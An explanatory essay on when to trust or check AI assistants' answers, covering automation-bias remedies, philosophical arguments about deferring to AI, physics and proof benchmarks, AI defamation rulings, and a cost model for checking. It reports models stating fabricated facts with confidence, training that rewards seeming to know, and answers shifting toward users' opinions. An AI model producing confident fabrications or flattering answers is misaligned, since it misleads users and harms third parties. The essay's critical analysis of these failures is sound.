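A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The table compares six remedies. They cannot be ranked precisely, because the studies behind them differ greatly and, for several, show only the direction of the effect.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
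|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the answer | Can reduce acceptance of wrong advice | Effort on every question |
| Arguments for and against the answer | Accepted wrong answers fell from 54 to 47 percent and accepted right ones rose from 60 to 68, in small groups | More to read |
| Expressions of uncertainty | In real conversations, a 10 percent higher ratio of checking to accepting | Little, if the doubt falls on the right claims |
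| Links to sources | Can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but can also raise trust when the source gives weak support | Opening and reading the page |
| Visible inconsistencies | Can reduce reliance on wrong answers | Noticing them, or asking again to expose them |
| General disclaimers | Followed by more checking and more challenging, with no sign that they single out wrong answers | Almost none |

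Deciding before seeing the model's answer is the best known of a group of techniques that make people think before they accept a recommendation. According to Biswas and Lin's summary of the research, these techniques may reduce excessive reliance, but they take effort. Few people would make that effort for every question, since the main attraction of the tool is speed. Deciding first suits important decisions and questions the person already knows something about, because someone who knows nothing about a subject can only compare the answer with a guess.

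Expressions of uncertainty take the reader almost no effort, but their usefulness is limited by how well the model is calibrated. Adjusting people's trust also does not necessarily improve their decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment with an older type of AI in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were correct.

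There is better evidence for links and inconsistencies. Kim and colleagues (2025) gave people answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Users can look for inconsistencies by repeating a question in a new chat or, better, by asking about related details. But people can be reassured by a link without opening it. An unopened link may be worse than no link, because the cited page often doesn't support the claim.

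A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to doubt. At best it makes people more cautious overall, which would help someone who accepts everything from a poor assistant but hurt someone who already rejects too much from a good one. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Bo and colleagues (2025) tried several interventions and found that people relied less on wrong advice but did not get better at relying on the model only when it was right.

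### Measuring one's own reliance

Unlike the other remedies, deciding first leaves a record, so people can find out which error they tend to make. They can write down their own answers to 40 questions from their work, ask the assistant, write down a final answer to each, and then look up the correct answers. The table shows possible results for an imaginary user who gets 24 right alone, with an assistant that gets 34 right.

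| First answer | Assistant's answer | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

This user ends up with 29 right answers, five more than alone. Giving up two correct answers for wrong advice was automation bias, and those errors would feel the most embarrassing afterwards. But the user missed six other correct answers by rejecting good advice, so a warning to trust the assistant less would be the wrong lesson. It would help more to look at the 16 questions that only the user or only the assistant got right, see whether the assistant's errors have something in common, such as recent rules or exact figures, and check those with particular care.

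The exercise misses omissions, because it scores only the questions the user thought to ask. For a longer answer, the user can list beforehand what a complete reply should cover. A tenant who asks for a summary of a lease might write down the rent, the deposit, repairs, and how either side can end the agreement. If the summary leaves out repairs, the tenant can notice the gap by checking the list, then look for the clause in the lease.

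## Whether to treat a model as an authority or as a fallible tool

A tenant who checks an assistant's summary of a lease against a list of what the summary should cover is treating the assistant as a tool that can miss things, while one who signs based on the summary is treating it as an authority. Which attitude makes sense depends on why a language model's answer deserves belief. Philosophers have long asked much the same question about human sources.

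### Testimony, instruments and authorities

An employer who wants to know California's minimum wage for fast-food workers could call the state's labour department, look up the figure in a payroll program or leave the matter to an accountant. An official who says "$20" on the phone gives testimony, which the employer believes partly because the official vouches for the figure and would have to answer for a mistake. A payroll program can't vouch for its figures, and the employer relies on it as people rely on a thermometer, because its readings have been right before. The employer may treat the accountant as an authority, and then stops weighing the question and adopts whatever the accountant concludes.

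The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than add to them, a view known as preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks whether this view could apply to AI systems. It uses the philosopher Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a person in a given field if it is in a much better position to know than that person, it can and will help them find out, and the person correctly believes all this. The same assistant could therefore be an authority on tax for a student but not for a tax lawyer.

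Lange thinks some AI systems meet this standard if authority requires superior reliability but not beliefs or an intention to communicate. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disagrees, arguing that high accuracy does not give an AI system genuine expertise, and so rejects the idea that people could have a duty to rely on its predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, treats AI systems as givers of testimony but calls them "pseudoexperts". People have to choose which ones to rely on, much as they choose between human experts.

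This dispute is partly about who or what deserves to be called an "expert". In practice, a reader has to decide whether to let a model's answer replace their own reasons.

### The case against deferring

A language model cannot be held accountable in the way an official can, who may be identified, reported to a superior and fired for giving an employer the wrong wage. The company behind the model could answer for its mistakes, but companies warn that answers may be wrong, in effect declining to vouch for any particular one.

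Another objection concerns how models are trained. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who care only about the impression they make and not about whether their words are true. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. Human raters tend to prefer full, fluent and polite answers and to mark down "I don't know", so training on their preferences rewards a model for seeming to know. On a strict reading of Frankfurt, a bullshitter also tries to disguise what they are doing, which would require a model to have intentions. DeVilling avoids this requirement by arguing that a process can produce "bullshit without bullshitter" if it rewards convincing assertions whether or not they are accurate.

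DeVilling describes a commercial model that, in October 2024, gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to live data, it apologized and withdrew the answer. DeVilling adds that even a model with well-calibrated internal confidence misleads people if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X".

Errors can also spread further when everyone consults the same source. Suppose 1,000 employers each ask a different adviser about a rule, and every adviser has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. About 50 employers will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on 5 percent of questions, the average is still 50, but all 1,000 employers get a wrong answer on one question in 20 and none do on the rest.

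Comparing answers stops working as a check when people ask the same model. Suppose two employers have separate advisers, each wrong once in 20 questions. If the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, both employers will be wrong only once in 400 questions. If they instead ask the same model, with the same error rate, both will be wrong once in 20, and their agreement will reassure them. Real assistants' answers vary between days and users, so their errors are less uniform than this. But two different products can share training data or search results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked into a matter separately.

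### Why reliability might be enough

A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but people trust it because its construction ties the reading to the temperature. An assistant connected to a clock would likewise give the right time in Tokyo, though it would care no more about truth than the assistant that made up the time. Frankfurt's distinction is therefore a good reason not to treat a fluent answer as a sincere speaker's word, but it doesn't show how often answers are wrong.

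The claim that training ignores truth is also too strong. Raters can mark down errors they notice, and automatic checks can reward correct results in mathematics and programming. DeVilling's own remedy is to teach raters to penalize unjustified assertions, which can work only if ratings can carry some information about truth.

The comparison with a thermometer is limited because a thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can test it over its whole intended range. An assistant answers questions about subjects as different as tax, poetry and heart disease, and its answers may track the facts closely in one field and hardly at all in another. Unlike a thermometer's readings, its answers can also shift with the user's opinions.

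Patients sensibly defer to doctors who are sometimes wrong, so fallibility alone is no reason to reject an authority. Zagzebski defends deferring mainly with what philosophers call the track-record argument, which holds that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement will tend to make you less accurate.

Take again an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time and a person who is right 80 percent of the time. If they answer 100 yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 23, and the assistant will be right on 19 of those. If the person always sides with the assistant, they will get 95 right. If a general habit of scepticism leads them to trust their own view in half of the disagreements, they will get about 87 right, which is seven or eight fewer.

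But suppose that in three of the four disagreements where the person is right, they have an official notice that the assistant lacks. If they overrule the assistant only in those three cases, they get 98 right, more than either would alone. Deferring is a good default here, but a person with a specific reason to overrule the assistant should do so.

Lange reaches a similar position through three objections to preemptionism. An authority may not have considered something the user knows, and its strong record can lead users to assume that it has. A system that also shapes what people read can entrench its own mistakes. People who set aside their own reasons may also be left with none, as when a doctor adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it relied on. These objections apply to some systems more than others. Lange describes AI systems as showing no hesitation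 and no accessible reasoning, but many language models now hedge and write out their reasoning, though neither reliably indicates accuracy.

The alternative that Lange proposes keeps the user's own reasons in play. Users should hold back from deferring, or reconsider, in four situations:

- The question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
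- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they should defer. In practice this is close to preemptionism with a list of exceptions, although Lange presents it as a rival. The exceptions are sensible, and the condition about validation matters most for language models, because people use them in many fields where nobody has measured their accuracy.

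### Proofs a computer can check

The most striking cases of people accepting a model's results come from mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists important open problems that AI agents have solved. They include the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the theory of when random connections form an endless network. OpenAI released a formal proof with the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, and the percolation result has one in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

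A checker like Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Readers don't need to know whether the model that wrote the proof was sincere, or how often it has been right before. The credentials of the person who prompted it don't matter either, and Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people behind such results had no formal mathematical expertise. A mathematician still has to check that the theorem's statement means what it should, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

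These results count against both sides of the argument about whether to treat models as authorities. Models solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so "fallible tool" can sound too modest. But mathematicians did not have to defer to the models, because they relied on the checker, which is plainly a tool.

### When the model was right and the answer key was wrong

Physics results can seldom be checked with a proof checker. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading specialist a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.30.

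The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then looked more closely, consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

The disagreements between Astra and the specialists were settled by redoing the calculations. If the specialists had been treated as authorities, correct answers would have stayed marked wrong. Trusting Astra would have worked well on these problems but badly on others, since without web access it failed on four and wrongly dismissed two of those as impossible to solve. Astra's answers were still useful before anyone knew who was right, because they showed the researchers where to look.

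This method can miss errors, because nobody had a reason to recheck an answer that matched the key. If a model and a specialist had both followed the same faulty paper, their shared mistake would have counted as a right answer. Two separate mistakes are unlikely to produce the same long decimal number, so this probably affected few problems, if any.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems based on published physics research, warns that a matching number does not by itself show that the reasoning is valid. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so Astra's 98 percent measures how often it got the right result. That is what a physicist needs from a calculation, but a reader who wants an explanation also needs the reasoning to be valid.

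Other agents made mistakes that an expert might have spotted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting data, although the question specified different data. It did not make that error when it had no web access.

### What takes the place of the check elsewhere

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics, after someone has built a theory and chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, AI agents are still poor at choosing such questions. Much of history, law and politics resembles those earlier stages, where checking settles only part of an answer.

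| Field | What a check can settle | Where to look | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a proof is valid | A proof checker | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Theoretical physics | Whether a calculated number is right | A separate calculation | Whether the theory describes the world |
| History | What a document says and when someone wrote it | The archive or a scholarly edition | Whether its writer was honest, and why people acted as they did |
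| Law | Whether a case exists and what the judge decided | The published judgment | Whether another court would apply it to different facts |
| Politics | Figures, votes and quotations | Official records and statistics | What caused a change, and whether it was a good one |

If an assistant writes that a king signed a treaty in March because he feared bankruptcy, a reader can check the month against the treaty. The evidence for his motive comes from letters and memoirs by people who may have had reasons to mislead, and the best available check is whether historians who worked from separate evidence reached the same view.

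Lawyers can quickly check whether a case exists, and those in the Mata case would have avoided a sanction by doing so. Checking how a rule applies to new facts is harder, because the answer may not be settled until a court rules, and a higher court can then change it. A good answer to such a question names the court, the date and any appeal.

A model's answers to political questions can't be checked for accuracy when they depend on values. For example, a model can't have an accuracy rate on whether California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers was a success, so it has no track record that would justify deferring to it. The closest thing to a check is hearing the case for each position from someone who holds it.

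### How courts treat a model's claims

Courts have had to decide whether a model's output counts as a statement of fact and who is responsible for it. In five cases from the United States and Germany, the answers depended heavily on the setting.

| Court and date | Output in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, May 2025 | ChatGPT's false claim to one journalist that a radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won |
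| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok's public post that a campaign group took a large share of its money from the federal government | Interim order against xAI |
| Munich, May 2026 | Google's AI Overviews linking two publishers to scams | Interim order against Google, which has announced an appeal |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Google's AI text on cheaper "scent twins" of branded perfumes | No liability for trademark use |
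| United States, July 2026 | Statements by Google's AI tools about the activist Robby Starbuck | Google failed to have the case dismissed |

The Georgia case began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). According to the law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew that such systems make things up, and within 90 minutes he knew this claim was false.

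Under Georgia law, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably have understood the output as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read it that way. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccuracies. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages, and any one of the three grounds was enough for OpenAI to win.

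The ruling has less bearing on ordinary users than the result suggests, because few of them are journalists who already doubt the answer and can quickly disprove it. Tedone expects the court's reasoning to become harder to justify as people trust AI more. If so, better models could weaken the companies' defence by making users less likely to heed warnings that answers may be false.

The Hamburg court considered how an average reader would understand a public post. On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on X listed Campact among organizations that supposedly depended on state funding. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. xAI had the chance to submit evidence but did not, so the court treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of its order (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court reasoned that users will give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok itself describes them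 as based on facts. It held that xAI had adopted the claims by presenting them on the account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* describes the order as a preliminary injunction, and each breach could cost xAI up to €250,000.

Google's search box suggested the German word for "scam" after one publisher's name, and the AI Overview for that search began by confirming the suspicion. Google argued in a Munich court that users could check the answer by following the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally free whoever made it from liability (LG München I, 2026). The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

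Google's defence assumed that people would open the pages under an overview, but an overview saves time only if they can mostly do without opening them. In this case the pages would also have been little help, because none of them connected the publishers with the dubious firms in the overview.

The court attributed the overview to Google because Google offers the AI and controls its algorithms. But it also held that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" and expresses nobody's conviction, according to the translation in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). In this view, a company can be responsible for a statement that nobody believes. This doesn't fit the philosophers' idea of testimony, in which the same person believes the claim and answers for it.

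The Berlin court treated an AI text as closer to a list of search results. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that each statement about the perfumes linked to a matching result, and that a reasonable user would not think Google was selling perfume. The Munich overview, by contrast, went beyond its sources and gave advice. The cases also involved different areas of law, as the perfume maker claimed trademark infringement, so they do not directly conflict.

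Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google lost its attempt to end that case. The suit can continue, but the decision does not establish that Google is liable. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) examines an unusual theory of fault in the suit, in which a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". If models can invent an embezzlement charge, they can also invent a confession, so what a chatbot says about its own company needs support from documents or people.

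The German orders weaken the objection that nobody is accountable for what a model writes. But in all five cases the plaintiffs were third parties affected by the output, not users who had relied on a wrong answer. A court order that protects Campact's reputation doesn't help an employer who pays the wrong wage because of an assistant's mistake. That employer has to decide in advance which answers to check.

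### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss if the user acts on a wrong one, d the chance that the check catches an error and c the cost of checking. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the rule is to check when

d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a small firm asks an assistant for a filing deadline. A wrong date would cost the firm $500, and having an employee check the answer costs $5 in time. If the assistant is right 98 percent of the time, the expected loss without a check is 0.02 × $500 = $10. The table compares a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors with one who catches 40 percent.

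| Accuracy (p) | Expected loss without a check | Saved when d = 0.8 | Saved when d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | $2.50 | $2 | $1 |
| 0.98 | $10 | $8 | $4 |
| 0.92 | $40 | $32 | $16 |
| 0.80 | $100 | $80 | $40 |

At 98 percent accuracy, the attentive reviewer saves $8 for $5 of work. The inattentive one saves only $4, less than the review costs, so the firm would do better to drop that review. But if a wrong date would cost $50,000, even the inattentive reviewer saves $400, and hiring a specialist to raise d, the share of errors caught, from 0.4 to 0.9 would save another $500.

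The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer does by "correcting" answers that were right, as the physicists' first answer key would have done to Astra's. If f is the chance that the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the rule becomes

d(1 − p)L − fpL > c

If the attentive reviewer wrongly rejects just 1 percent of right answers (f = 1 percent), the saving falls from $8 to $3.10, which is less than the $5 cost. Wrong rejections matter more when the assistant is good, because nearly all the answers the reviewer sees are right. In the experiment with exam problems, people wrongly rejected far more than 1 percent of the right answers. Looking up the deadline on the official site avoids most of this problem, because the reviewer then checks the answer against a source rather than a hunch.

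The value of p has to be estimated for the kind of question being asked. Suppose the firm asks 100 questions, 90 about settled matters, on which the assistant is right 99 percent of the time, and ten about recent rules, on which it is right 80 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 97.1 percent. With d at 0.4 and the same costs, checking only the ten questions about recent rules would save $400 for $50 of work, a net gain of $350. Checking all 100, as the average seems to justify, would save $580 for $500 of work, a net gain of $80.

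Published scores can mislead in the same way. Astra scored 98 percent on physics problems with definite answers, and 92 percent on the same problems without web search. GLM 5.3 scored 42 percent even with web search. These figures don't estimate how often any model gets a filing deadline right. Even for physics, 49 right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 90 percent to nearly 100. In the firm's case, a check is clearly worthwhile at the low end of that range and clearly not at the high end.

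A firm needs a lot of evidence before it skips checks. With an inattentive reviewer and the costs above, skipping makes sense only if the assistant is wrong less than 2.5 percent of the time. It would take about 120 right answers in a row to make a higher error rate unlikely. The firm has to restart the count for each new kind of question, and preferably also after a major change to the product.

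The firm can also measure d by changing a date or figure in 20 answers it has already verified, mixing these with unchanged ones and counting how many of the altered answers the reviewer catches. The number of unchanged answers the reviewer rejects gives a rough idea of f. Some of the altered answers should instead have a necessary detail missing, because reviewers usually do worse on omissions, where nothing on the page looks wrong.

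The loss L should include harm to other people. Someone who searched for the Munich publisher and saw the word "scam" lost little by believing it, but the publisher could lose a customer. A user who counts only their own loss will check too rarely when an answer is about someone else.

The company that runs the assistant can spread the cost of a check over everyone who sees the same text. If 10,000 people read an overview that has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and an error would cost each of them $1, the expected loss is $200. A $5 check that catches 80 percent of errors would reduce that loss by $160. LG München I considered such a check feasible, at least after a complaint, because Google could compare its overview with the pages behind it. By the time of the judgment, searches for the publisher were returning an overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious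 firm.
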